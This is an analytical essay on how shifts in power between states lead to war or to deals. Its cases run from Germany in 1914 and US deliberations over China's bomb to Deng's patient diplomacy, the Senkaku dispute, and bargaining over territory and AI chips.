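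Research on how people make choices over time suggests another reason why leaders might procrastinate. In the standard model, people discount each further year at the same rate. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, describe evidence that people discount most steeply between now and the near future, which can lead them to reverse their own plans. Suppose that restraining a rival would cost $1 billion this year, $1.5 billion next year and $2.25 billion the year after, and that a leader counts any future cost at half its size. Acting next year feels like a cost of $0.75 billion, so the leader waits, intending to act then. But when next year comes, acting immediately costs $1.5 billion and acting a year later feels like about $1.1 billion, so the leader waits again.

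Streich and Levy show that discounting the near future this heavily makes cooperation harder to sustain when both sides can cheat. So shortsighted leaders may reach agreements sooner than patient ones but also be quicker to break them.

They also report that people discount gains more than losses. If leaders do the same, a rising state, which is waiting for a gain, should be less patient than a declining state facing a loss, and a permanent deal would be easier. This prediction doesn't fit well with Edelstein's account of patient rising states and distracted declining ones, and I would not rely much on either pattern without better measurements of real leaders.

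### Why a rising state might settle early

A rising state may worry that its rise will stall. Suppose A thinks it has only an even chance of reaching 0.7 and will otherwise stay at 0.3. It expects 0.5 tomorrow on average, so waiting is worth 0.8 and it will accept a permanent share of 0.4. If B still expects A to reach 0.7, it will concede up to 0.5, and both can gain from a deal. But if B has the same doubts, it will concede only 0.4. Shared doubts therefore lower the share A would get in a settlement without giving either state a new reason to settle, so A should try to hide its doubts from B.

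Uncertainty matters more if leaders dislike risk. Suppose they value a share by its square root, a common way to represent caution. An even chance of 0.3 or 0.7 is then worth about the same to them as a certain 0.48, so they would give up only about 0.02 of the average share to avoid the gamble. If tomorrow might instead bring everything or nothing, with equal odds, they would accept a certain 0.25. Caution is a strong reason to settle early only when the possible futures are very far apart.

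The costs of rivalry push in the same direction, and a rising state may bear more of them than its rival. If rivalry costs A 0.3 and B 0.1, A will accept a permanent share as low as 0.35, while B will concede up to 0.55. If B knows how much the rivalry is hurting A, it can offer A much less than an even split and expect A to agree.

Other states may also settle without the one that holds out. When Britain slowed the negotiations over the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that set up the European single market, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own. Fearon compares this risk to a higher discount rate, since a state can't count on future gains from a deal that may exclude it.

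## The realist view that fear of decline causes major wars

Long before anyone wrote down a bargaining model, realists argued that fear of decline causes wars. Realism is a family of theories in which states compete for power and security because no higher authority protects them. In the realist account of preventive war, a state that expects to weaken fights while its chances are still good, because it would otherwise face a stronger rival's demands or a war on worse terms. In *Preventive War*, Levy sums up this reasoning as "better now than later". He distinguishes preventive war from pre-emption, in which a state expects an imminent attack and tries to strike first. A state that pre-empts would rather not fight at all, whereas one with a preventive motive wants a war soon and may try to provoke its rival into starting it.

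### Copeland's theory

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland tried to explain which declining states would act on this fear. He defines a major war as an all-out war that involves all the great powers and could end the independence of at least one of them. He argues that dominant military powers are the most likely to start one, when their leaders expect a deep and unavoidable decline. A weak state would probably lose such a war, and a rising state has reason to wait. He calls his argument "dynamic differentials theory" because it concerns differences in power and how they change over time.

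Copeland distinguishes between military power, economic power and "potential power", which includes population and natural resources. A state with the best army but a smaller economy and population than its rival has the most reason to be pessimistic, since the rival can later turn its people and wealth into a bigger army. If leaders expect only a mild decline, they are more likely to look for allies, spend more on arms, or take a hard line in a crisis and accept some risk of war.

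The number of great powers also affects the risk of a major war. Suppose the declining state has an army of strength 10 and three rivals have armies of strength 6 each. It could beat any one of them but not all three, and even beating one might leave it too weak to resist the others. Copeland therefore expects a major war among several great powers only if the declining state is much stronger than each of the rest. When there are only two great powers, the declining state has one serious opponent, and he thinks it might attack even if the two are about equal. Levy adds that a declining state among several great powers has a better chance of finding allies to help deter its rival later.

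So the same decline should be more dangerous between two superpowers. The Cold War is the obvious test, but it never produced a major war. Copeland argues that fear of decline still made leaders take bigger risks in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. His argument is hard to check because nuclear weapons gave both sides a reason to avoid war whichever way the balance was moving.

Copeland also applies the argument to Japan in 1941. Other countries' trade restrictions threatened to cut Japan off from the resources it needed, and its leaders attacked the United States because they thought waiting would be worse. Levy treats this as an exception because weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones. The case also fits poorly with the argument's emphasis on dominant powers. According to Responsible Statecraft, Copeland's later books on trade and war develop a broader approach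 he calls "dynamic realism".

### Power transition theory

An older theory expects the rising state, rather than the declining one, to attack. A. F. K. Organski proposed it in 1958 and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). They see world politics as a hierarchy in which one dominant nation shapes the rules. A country that was weak when others made those rules may grow quickly and come to resent them, but it can't do much about them while it is still weak. War becomes likely when this dissatisfied challenger has roughly caught up with the dominant nation.

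Organski and Kugler argue that a nearly even balance of power endangers peace rather than keeping it. Such a balance usually arises because one country's economy, society and government develop faster than another's. They think a challenger content with the existing rules can overtake the leader peacefully. That contentment matters much less in Copeland's theory, because the declining state can't be sure it will last.

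Power transition theory has trouble explaining why a challenger would fight at parity when it could wait a few years and be stronger. Copeland's theory avoids this problem, but he has to explain why states that seemed to be rising also started wars, as Germany did in 1939. He argues that German leaders expected the Soviet Union to outgrow Germany.

Germany before the First World War can support either theory, because it was rising relative to Britain but declining relative to Russia. What German leaders said is therefore important evidence for deciding between the two.

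### Germany in 1914

Germany had perhaps the best army in Europe, but Russia had more than twice as many people and was modernising its army and railways. Germany faced enemies on two sides, so it planned to defeat France quickly, while Russia was still assembling its forces, and then turn east. Better railways would let Russia assemble its forces sooner, leaving Germany less time to defeat France. According to Levy, German military leaders were confident that they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose one against Russia and France together.

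In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German General Staff, told his Austrian counterpart that "to wait any longer meant a diminishing of our chances" and that Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower. A few weeks later he told the German foreign secretary that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he saw no alternative to a preventive war. Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* recounts both conversations and argues that Moltke won over the Kaiser and the civilian leaders that summer.

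The generals also thought the moment was favorable. They believed that the Russian army lacked confidence and that the French army was poorly trained because it was switching from two to three years of military service. They rated Germany's howitzers and rifles above those of its enemies. Lambi writes in *Epilogue* that the army saw the crisis of 1914 as its opportunity for the preventive war it had advocated since 1912.

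But German leaders had turned down such proposals several times. Earlier in 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, resisted the generals' pressure because he didn't think a great war would solve Germany's problems. The generals themselves thought an attack on Germany was unlikely in the near future. Fear of Russia can't easily explain why war came in July rather than in an earlier crisis, unless one also considers the assassination in Sarajevo and Austria's decision to move against Serbia.

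Many historians think Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk. He may have hoped that Austria could defeat Serbia without a wider war, or that the crisis would split Russia from its allies. At the end of July he urged Austria to stop at Belgrade and negotiate. Copeland interprets such moves as attempts to make Russia look like the aggressor. But Germany would have wanted Russia to mobilise first in either case, to win domestic support for a war it sought or to justify one it had failed to avoid. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), gives much more weight than Copeland does to decisions made in Vienna, Belgrade, St. Petersburg and Paris.

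Germany's decline was also partly its own doing. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)*, in 1914-1918-online, explains that in the 1890s Germany had a population about 50 percent larger than France's but a smaller standing army, and left many eligible men undrafted. In the following decade its leaders favored the navy and used the army's budget to get their way in parliament. Drafting more men might have delayed the decline, though Russia would still have had a larger population.

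There is strong evidence that the generals wanted a preventive war, but much weaker evidence that the whole government set out to start one. Fearon's more modest view, that fear of decline made leaders more willing to take risks, fits the civilians better because they had other reasons to enter the crisis. Levy says he knows of no war for which a preventive motive alone was sufficient.

### Declines that did not lead to war

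By 1900 the United States had a larger economy than Britain and was building a modern navy. Britain chose to accommodate the United States. After a dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895, Britain accepted arbitration, and in 1901 it agreed to let the United States alone build and control a canal across Central America. It then moved warships from the Americas to waters closer to home.

This case counts against the simple claim that decline causes war, but it is a weaker objection to Copeland. Britain had the strongest navy but a small army, and also had to worry about France, Russia and Germany. A war with the United States would have exposed Canada to invasion while leaving Britain's European rivals untouched. Expectations about American intentions probably mattered too. Levy argues that a declining state is more likely to act if it expects its rival to use its new strength for war or blackmail.

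Both countries were also fairly democratic by the standards of the time. Randall Schweller, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), argued that authoritarian leaders of declining states had usually preferred preventive war and that no democracy had ever started one. Levy thinks "never" is too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant. A war hurts elected leaders politically right away, while the harm from waiting may not come until their successors are in office.

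The United States came closer to using force in the early 1960s, when China was developing a nuclear bomb. Intelligence agencies expected a first test in 1963 or 1964. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), many policymakers thought war with China was inevitable, and intelligence analysts warned in a 1960 estimate that nuclear weapons would make Chinese leaders more likely to misjudge risks.

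One of President Kennedy's officials later recalled that Kennedy used to wonder aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) uses declassified documents to show that officials had begun contingency plans for air attacks, although Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in 1988 that such discussions had been only talk. Kennedy also sought help from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who refused. After talks with a Taiwanese general in 1963, officials became more interested in covert action, including a possible commando raid from Taiwan.

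Late that year Robert Johnson, a State Department official, judged that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia and that attacking without Soviet support would be politically damaging. A department study from October 1963 concluded that the bomb would help China deter attacks on its territory, according to the National Security Archive. Bundy still found the use of force attractive. But by the late summer of 1964 President Lyndon Johnson was running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation, and the Soviets were still unwilling to join in. China tested its bomb on October 16.

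American intelligence also wrongly assumed that the first bomb would use plutonium. It used enriched uranium, so a strike aimed mainly at plutonium production might have failed to stop the test. Levy notes that preventive strikes are less attractive when the target could rebuild within a few years, and American planners couldn't be sure they knew what to hit.

China in 1964 was far weaker than the United States and would remain so for decades. The bomb suddenly increased China's power but did not threaten the United States with the deep decline that Copeland describes. The case is more useful as evidence that leaders can seriously consider preventive action, look for partners, and then decide to accept the outcome, in this case a nuclear-armed China.

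### How often power shifts lead to war

The best-known estimate of how often power shifts lead to war comes from the political scientist Graham Allison. The Belfer Center's *Destined for War* reports that he found 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and that 12 of them ended in war. He calls this pattern Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Athens' rise and the fear it caused in Sparta.

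With only 16 cases, reclassifying one changes the result by about six percentage points, so the choice of cases matters. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists further candidates under review. A replication at New York University, described in *Harvard v NYU*, assembled 21 cases but left three out of its calculation because they were mainly struggles over religion or dynastic succession and so had little bearing on the United States and China today.

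Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent got a much lower figure by counting differently. In the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* (2011), they looked at every case since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of economic output for at least five years. War broke out close to the transition in one to four of the 18 cases (6–22%). In 11 to 15 cases the declining state retrenched, meaning that it cut its commitments, spent less on its military or relied more on allies. Declining powers were also 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute. Faster decline led to more retrenchment, the opposite of what we would expect if leaders usually responded to rapid decline with war.

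Neither figure gives the odds of war between the United States and China. Allison chose cases where the rivalry already looked dangerous, while MacDonald and Parent included great powers that slipped a place in the rankings without fearing for their survival. Copeland's theory covers only dominant military powers facing severe decline, and there are few historical examples of these. Still, MacDonald and Parent's results are good evidence that great powers can manage decline in several ways and that most declining powers avoid war.

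Another approach is to start with wars and ask what motivated them. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* examined 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 and estimated that 29% (about 23) were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19–33%. The share with a preventive motive may be smaller, since this figure includes pre-emptive wars. The estimate also leaves out power shifts that passed without a war.

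Testing whether the preventive motive raises the risk of war requires comparing states that had it with states that did not. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, did this and found that the motive was common but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. By contrast, *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) used a statistical model of how strong each state could expect to become, and found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rose, other states became more likely to attack it.

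The newer approach is closer to the theory, which concerns what leaders expect rather than how power has already changed. But researchers still have to estimate those expectations. Levy points out that standard measures of national power miss many of the changes that leaders feared most, such as Russia's army reforms and railway modernisation before 1917, or Iraq's nuclear programme. Lemke's result may partly reflect this problem, so it doesn't show that fear of decline is harmless.

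The kind of war the declining state can fight may also matter. The political scientist Dong Sun Lee studied fourteen power shifts among great powers over two centuries and argued that war is more likely when the declining state has a strategy of rapid manoeuvre than when it expects a war of attrition. A quick victory involves smaller losses, which makes fighting now more attractive. Germany's plan for 1914 fits this argument well, although the resulting war became one of attrition.

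### Why fear of decline does not rule out a deal

Bargaining theorists think the realist argument is incomplete. Even if Germany feared Russia's growth, both countries would lose enormously from a war, so realists still have to explain why the two didn't find terms that both preferred to war. Fearon's answer is the commitment problem, which in Powell's version leads to war only when the shift in power is large and rapid.

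Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state doesn't limit its own growth. States have sometimes created demilitarised zones or given up weapons programmes to reassure a rival. In his model, power shifts never cause war if the two sides can negotiate over what makes them strong. Russia might, for example, have reassured Germany by slowing its railway building. But the railways also mattered to its alliance with France and its rivalry with Austria, so slowing them would have weakened Russia in those relationships.

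Realists reply that a deal must survive changes in what the rising state wants. Jervis, in *Theories of International Relations*, describes the concern that motives are hard to discern and that a peaceful state may not remain so. A treaty signed by a friendly government may offer little protection under its successor. Fearon's explanation doesn't depend on doubts about motives, and *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* traces preventive attacks to doubts about secret arms programmes instead.

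The reply is reasonable, but it probably implies more major wars than actually occur. Nobody can know another state's future intentions, yet most declines pass without a major war. The uncertainty also includes outcomes that favor the declining state, since a hostile rival may become friendlier or run into trouble at home. Uncertainty helps explain why a declining state might distrust a promise, but explaining why it would choose war also requires knowing how far it expects to fall and how much damage the war would do.

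Both theories also tend to neglect what the rising state does to avoid provoking an attack. German leaders had once worried that Britain would destroy their growing fleet in port, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807. By 1914 it was Russia that had reason to be careful. Levy asks why, if Germany had such a strong motive for war, Russia confronted Germany instead of buying time until the Russian army was ready. He suggests that the two governments may have misjudged the changing balance of power or measured it differently, or that domestic politics may have pushed Russia into taking a stand.

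## Deng Xiaoping's strategy of patience

China after the Cold War is the best-known recent case of a rising state that tried not to alarm a stronger one. Many accounts trace its caution to *taoguang yanghui*, a guideline usually translated as "hide your strength, bide your time". They attribute it to Deng Xiaoping, who became China's most powerful leader in the late 1970s.

### What Deng said

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and the United States and other countries imposed sanctions. Over the next two and a half years, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, an American-led coalition quickly defeated Iraq, and the Soviet Union broke up. In remarks printed in his *Selected Works*, Deng told senior officials in September 1989 to observe the situation coolly, hold their ground and act calmly. In December 1990 he said that China should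 not try to lead the developing world because it wasn't strong enough, but that it couldn't simply do nothing.

Others later combined remarks like these into a short list of maxims, and *taoguang yanghui* became the most famous. The encyclopedia article *Hide your strength, bide your time* finds no evidence that Deng spoke the words usually attributed to him, and dates his first use of a similar phrase to 1992, when he said that China would have to work quietly for some years before it had more influence in the world. The phrase seems to have become prominent only in the mid-1990s, when the Foreign Ministry and Zheng Bijian, a senior Party theorist, used it to restrain hardliners, including some in the army. It may never have been official policy.

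The phrase's meaning is also disputed. In *Diplomatic words of wisdom*, Yang (2011), a Chinese diplomat, translates it literally as "hide brightness, nourish obscurity". He recalls a senior American counterpart asking when China would take out the sword it was hiding under the table. He considers this reading a distortion. He says that in classical Chinese the two halves of the phrase referred to sages who withdrew from public life and to people who quietly improved themselves. He thinks it recommends modesty and hard work in good times as well as bad, and has "nothing to do with revenge or aggression."

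Yang is probably right that "hide your strength" sounds more sinister than the original. But he also says the phrase is about pursuing far-sighted goals, and in 1992 Deng linked present restraint to later influence. A state that keeps a low profile while its economy grows will gain bargaining power whether or not it meant to conceal anything. We can't tell from the phrase what China's leaders intended to do with that power.

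### Leaving the islands to the next generation

Deng's approach to a group of small, uninhabited islands in the East China Sea is easier to document. Japan has administered them since 1972 and calls them the Senkakus. China also claims them and calls them the Diaoyu Islands. Whoever owns them can claim rights to more of the surrounding sea, which may contain oil and gas.

In October 1978 Deng visited Tokyo to mark a new peace treaty. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Meeting between Prime Minister Fukuda and Vice Premier Deng* (1978), a translated Japanese transcript, describes him bringing up the islands near the end of the meeting, as though he had suddenly remembered them. He said his generation might not be wise enough to resolve the issue, but "the next generation will probably have more wisdom than us". Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda thanked him for the frank discussion and didn't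 mention the islands.

According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Set aside dispute and pursue joint development*, Deng said at a press conference that day that the two countries had agreed to leave the islands out of their talks, both when they established relations and when they negotiated the treaty. The following year China proposed developing the nearby resources jointly. The ministry's explanation of this policy begins with the principle that the territory belongs to China, and adds that setting a dispute aside does not mean giving up sovereignty.

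Japan denies that it agreed to shelve the dispute. In The Japan Times' *78 Senkaku accord unrecognized* (2010), Foreign Minister Seiji Maehara says that Deng made the proposal "one-sidedly". The Diplomat (2015) reports that China has been much more open about an informal arrangement, whereas the Japanese government says that its published diplomatic records rule one out. Fukuda's silence is consistent with either account. Japan has a reason to deny an agreement, since agreeing to shelve a dispute would mean admitting that there is one.

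The offer to wait also followed a show of force. Eldridge describes how many armed Chinese fishing boats gathered near the islands in April 1978, which surprised Japanese officials.

Japan and China could each think that waiting would improve its position, which made a permanent settlement unlikely. Fravel points out in *Explaining Stability in the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands Dispute* that each further year of Japanese administration strengthens Japan's legal claim. China held none of the islands and didn't have the navy to take and defend them, especially against Japan's American ally. But it could keep its claim alive just by issuing statements, and it had little reason to compromise if it might get a better deal later.

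Deferring the dispute did not stop the situation from changing. When the Japanese government bought three of the islands from a private owner in 2012, Chinese officials protested that the purchase violated the agreement to shelve the issue. Japan says there was never such an agreement, which made it a poor basis for the complaint.

### Where China settled instead

Fravel (2005), in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, found that China had offered substantial compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949. This suggests that China did not always prefer to wait until it was stronger, since that preference would have given it reason to avoid settling these disputes.

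| Type of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise | Settled by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land borders | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 17 |

China usually received less than half of the disputed land. It took 6% in its settlement with Nepal and about 22% with Kazakhstan, and it dropped most of its claim to 28,000 square kilometres of mountains in Tajikistan. China made eight of the compromises in the 1990s, while its power was growing quickly. Britain and Portugal agreed to hand over Hong Kong and Macao without any territorial concession from China.

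Fravel argues that Chinese leaders compromised when they felt insecure at home. After a revolt in Tibet in 1959, they offered concessions to Burma, Nepal and India, whose help they needed to control the border. During separatist violence in Xinjiang in the 1990s, they settled with the Central Asian states next door, and Kazakhstan sent suspected separatists back to China. When Chinese leaders faced no such threat, they usually waited. Unrest made rivalry with its neighbors more harmful to China, which gave it a reason to settle early.

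Three compromises don't fit this pattern, including a 2004 agreement with Russia over river islands. But the theory explains the timing of the others well. Changes in China's power can't explain it, since Fravel judges that China's relative strength on land had been roughly constant since 1949. That steady strength may also help explain why China was more willing to settle on land than at sea. It had less to gain by waiting on land than at sea, where its navy was weak but likely to improve. Remote islands also had little effect on unrest at home, and disputing them did China almost no harm.

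Deng treated the two kinds of dispute differently. In Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Excerpts from the Meeting between Mikhail Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping* (1989), he complains that Russia had taken more than 1.5 million square kilometres from China through unequal treaties, but says China will still settle the border on the basis of those treaties. He also recalls suggesting that a later generation decide about the Diaoyu Islands. In 1991, China and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on the eastern part of their border that gave China about 52% of the disputed areas.

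Chinese patience also has limits. Fravel (2007), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, finds that China mostly used force over territory after its bargaining power in the dispute had declined and its leaders had become more pessimistic about getting what they wanted. China can be rising overall and still behave like a declining state in a particular dispute.

### What patience does

In the two-period war model, B's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and B fights because A will leave it only 0.2 of the prize tomorrow. Now suppose B thinks A might be content with the existing division and leave B 0.7. If B thinks this is 50% likely, it will accept 0.85 today instead of fighting. If B thinks it is 80% likely, it will accept 0.7, which is what B would get if power weren't shifting. By lowering B's fear, A avoids both a war and the concessions it would otherwise have to make while it is weak.

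But an ambitious A has as much reason to appear content as a content one, so B can learn little from peaceful statements. Giving up land is more persuasive because A loses something by it. But if China settled its borders mainly to control its own frontier regions, those settlements were weak evidence about its intentions toward Taiwan or the Senkakus.

A low profile can also hide how large the shift will be. Deng told Fukuda that China would probably still be poor after modernising and would still need Japan's help, and he may well have believed it. China could delay buying conspicuous weapons but could hardly hide its economic growth from the countries it traded with, so patience probably hid its intentions more than its size.

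Waiting also keeps a state from fixing terms too early. At the same meeting, Deng complained that the United States wanted China to promise not to take Taiwan by force. He refused, although he said China would respect "the reality of Taiwan". A promise made in 1978 would have reflected that year's balance of power, and China would have had to break it openly to use the strength it gained later.

China already had nuclear weapons and was an unlikely target for an American invasion. It had more to fear from trade restrictions, arms embargoes and an alliance of worried neighbors, all of which could have slowed its rise.

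### A plan to displace the United States?

*The long game* (Doshi, 2021) argues that China's restraint was part of a strategy to displace American power. Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, bases this on a large collection of Chinese Communist Party documents. He thinks that from 1989 to 2008 China quietly tried to weaken America's ability to coerce it. It bought mines, submarines and missiles that could keep American ships away, and put off acquiring aircraft carriers, which would have been vulnerable and would have unsettled its neighbors. It joined regional organizations partly to reassure its neighbors and partly to stop the United States from using the organizations against it.

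In Doshi's account, Chinese leaders concluded after the 2008 financial crisis that the United States was weakening, and they began to build their own power in Asia with aircraft carriers, overseas bases and a new development bank. He says a third, global phase began after Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump in 2016.

Doshi's best evidence is that Party leaders explicitly tied the low-profile guideline to their assessment of American power, and revised it when that assessment changed. In July 2009, President Hu Jintao told Chinese diplomats to continue *taoguang yanghui* but also to "actively accomplish something". Doshi interprets this as a new strategy, but Yang cites the same speech as proof of continuity because he thinks Deng's guideline always included achieving something.

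China's behavior at sea supports Doshi on this point. In December 2008 Chinese government ships entered the waters around the Senkakus for the first time, though Fravel considered the reason unclear. By *Things Fall Apart* (2015), he thought China's assertive maritime claims had begun to undo its good relations with its neighbors.

Xi Jinping, who took over from Hu in 2012, has been even less modest. Since 2017 he has often spoken of "great changes unseen in a century", and in January 2021 he said that "time and momentum are on our side". A state trying to hide a power shift would not normally say this. Xi may have thought that the United States could no longer stop China's rise, or that China had to advertise its strength to get concessions. He was also speaking to Party officials, who welcome reassurance.

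Some Chinese scholars doubt that there is a grand strategy. Wang Jisi of Peking University, whom Doshi quotes, said that no amount of "racking our brains" would produce a strategy covering all of China's interests. Doshi's own timeline partly supports this view. He attributes each change of strategy to events that Beijing did not plan, such as the fall of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis and Trump's election. This looks more like a lasting ambition, pursued as opportunities arose, than a plan with a schedule.

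Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, dispute the ambition as well. They analyzed 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, and concluded that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". They argue that China cares mainly about its borders, sovereignty and trade, and that its claims have not expanded as its power has grown. They note that the government teaches schoolchildren that China doesn't want to replace the United States, so it presumably wants its own people to believe this. A commentary of the same title in Pekingnology, a newsletter on China, replies to critics who dismiss such language as a way to "buy time". It argues that once a government has repeated a message to 1.4 billion people, openly contradicting it becomes politically damaging.

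That may be true, but governments have often changed course after years of peaceful rhetoric, and the Party has unusual control over what its citizens hear. In *Correspondence*, a set of letters responding to the article, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) object that searching for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Chinese officials use when they criticize it. They add that China has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals are the same. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, by contrast, welcomes the article as a "much-needed challenge to the consensus".

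Kang and colleagues make a good case that China's territorial claims are old and fairly stable. But a state with fixed aims can still gain by waiting, since it can press the same claims later with a stronger navy. The argument about patience requires only that Chinese leaders expected better terms later. Whether they also want to replace the United States as the leading power matters much more for how far China would go once it had the chance than for why it waited.

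### Why the United States traded with China

American leaders may have seen that China was growing, but they helped it in the 1970s and 1980s because they wanted a partner against the Soviet Union. Japan had similar reasons, and the Wilson Center's *Deng Xiaoping Visits Tokyo, October 1978 and February 1979* describes how strategic and economic interests led Japan to support Chinese modernisation.

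The Soviet collapse removed the original reason for American cooperation with China, and after Tiananmen some members of Congress wanted to revoke China's most-favored-nation status, which gave its exports the same low tariffs that most other countries received. Congress could review this status every year. But American companies wanted to trade with China. In 2000 President Bill Clinton argued that joining the World Trade Organization would require China to open its markets, while the United States only had to maintain the access it already gave. He also hoped that trade and the internet would make China freer. Congress made China's trade status permanent that year, and China joined the organization in 2001.

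Containment, by contrast, would have brought an immediate loss and an uncertain benefit. Suppose the United States would have lost 0.1 by restricting trade, and would later lose 0.5 if China became powerful and hostile. The restrictions would have been worthwhile only if they made that outcome at least 20 percentage points less likely, which was a lot to expect if Japan and Europe continued to trade with China. In 2000 China's economy was only about an eighth the size of America's, and nobody could be sure China would keep growing or remain hostile to American aims. It was therefore the kind of distant threat that Edelstein expects leaders to put off dealing with.

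China was less patient about trade than about territory. It left sovereignty disputes open where it expected its position to improve, but wanted a lasting commitment on the trade that was making it stronger. Doshi describes how hard China worked to end the annual American reviews of its trade status, because losing access to the American market could have seriously damaged its economy. In exchange for better access to the Chinese market, the United States gave up a threat it could have renewed every year. By 2014 China's economy had passed 60% of America's, a level that, by Doshi's count, no American adversary had reached in more than a century.

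## Bargaining over the sources of power, from territory to chips

When the United States gave China permanent trade status, it also affected the future balance of power, because the trade made China stronger. Most of the models so far assume that power shifts on a fixed schedule, whatever the two states agree. But governments also negotiate over the sources of power, such as territory, weapons programmes and, more recently, chips. A concession of this kind can start a dangerous shift in power, though a well-designed deal can also prevent one.

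### Concessions in thin slices

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) asked whether two states can stay at peace when every concession strengthens the state that receives it. In his model, A and B share a territory worth 1 per period. In each period A proposes a border, and B accepts it or fights. A's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so any territory that B concedes in one period improves A's odds in the next. The winner of a war keeps the whole territory.

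A can keep B from fighting at the start by asking for less, even though B can see where this leads. If B accepts, it keeps the rest of its land in peace for another period but faces slightly worse odds if it fights later. When the slice is thin enough, the period of peace makes up for the lost strength.

In the simplest case, A's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. A can then take an extra *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)² of the territory in each period, where *c*<sub>B</sub> is B's cost of war and δ is the discount factor. If the cost is 1 and δ is 0.9, A takes 0.01 per period. Starting from an even split, B loses all its territory after 50 periods without a war. If land had no effect on military strength, A could take 0.1 immediately but no more after that. Because land brings power, B gives up less at once, but it eventually loses everything.

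Whether the concessions ever stop depends on how much strength a piece of land adds. Suppose gaining 0.1 of the territory raises A's chance of winning by only 0.05, perhaps because fortifications let a small state hold off a larger one. With the same cost and discount factor, A ends up with 0.7 of the territory wherever the border starts. If the same gain raises A's chance by 0.2, the outcome depends on the starting border. A eventually takes everything if it begins with more than 0.4 of the territory, and shrinks to 0.1 if it begins with less.

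Fearon's peaceful result requires power to change smoothly. Suppose A holds half the land but has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. A would rather fight than keep that border, and B would normally give up a little land to satisfy A. But if the next strip contains a ridge that would raise A's chance of winning above about 0.73, B prefers to fight now. Fearon gives the Golan Heights as an example of such territory.

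The same thing happens if the states can't divide the territory into small enough pieces. A sufficiently patient state will fight rather than make the smallest possible concession, however small it is. Fearon finds that war is then most likely when power is moderately out of balance. Near equals have no reason to fight over the border, and a very weak state doesn't find it worthwhile to challenge a very strong one.

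### Why a rising state might limit its own growth

Chadefaux lets the states bargain separately over the prize and over the weapons that decide who would win it. In the two-period war model, A could keep the peace if B believed A's promise to give it 0.3 tomorrow instead of 0.2. If A gives up enough weapons to raise B's chance of winning tomorrow from 0.3 to 0.4, B can believe the promise because it will be strong enough to insist on it. Chadefaux proves that this works however large or fast the shift in power is, as long as the states can adjust their weapons finely and value them only for fighting.

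His example of the Washington Naval Treaty nearly meets these conditions. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States planned to build one "second to none" and had the money to do it. Some officials on both sides thought a war between them was possible. In 1922 the two countries agreed with Japan, France and Italy to limit their fleets, and the United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Battleships took years to build, were hard to hide and had little use outside war.

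It is harder to show that the treaty prevented a war, since Britain and the United States might have stayed at peace anyway. Chadefaux replies that successful bargains over power are easy to overlook. A state that expects its growth to provoke a rival may never build the ships, leaving historians nothing to count.

He also explains how such bargains fail. A first nuclear weapon changes the balance all at once, so there may be no concession of the right size. Leaders can't hand over morale or experience, though he thinks this matters less because both are of little use without weapons. Disarming for one rival may leave a state weak against another. Voters and soldiers may also object. Many in the Japanese army considered a follow-up to the Washington treaty a betrayal, and in 1930 an assassin attacked the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, after he signed it. A later government may also rebuild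 what an earlier one gave up.

The most serious difficulty arises when the source of power is also valuable in itself. Farmland feeds people as well as armies, and Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economy just to reassure its neighbors. Fearon's peaceful result then holds only if both states care equally about the future. A patient rising state will make large concessions now because it expects to recover them later. If the rising state is too impatient to make those concessions, a declining state that cares about the future may fight.

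### How chips differ from territory

Compute resembles farmland more than battleships because it has economic as well as military value. Companies use it to run chatbots and discover drugs, and armies can use it to analyze intelligence and plan operations. It also helps developers build better AI. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and attributes the gap partly to America's advantage in compute. If the United States sells chips to China, it therefore gives up some of its future bargaining power, as B does when it gives up land.

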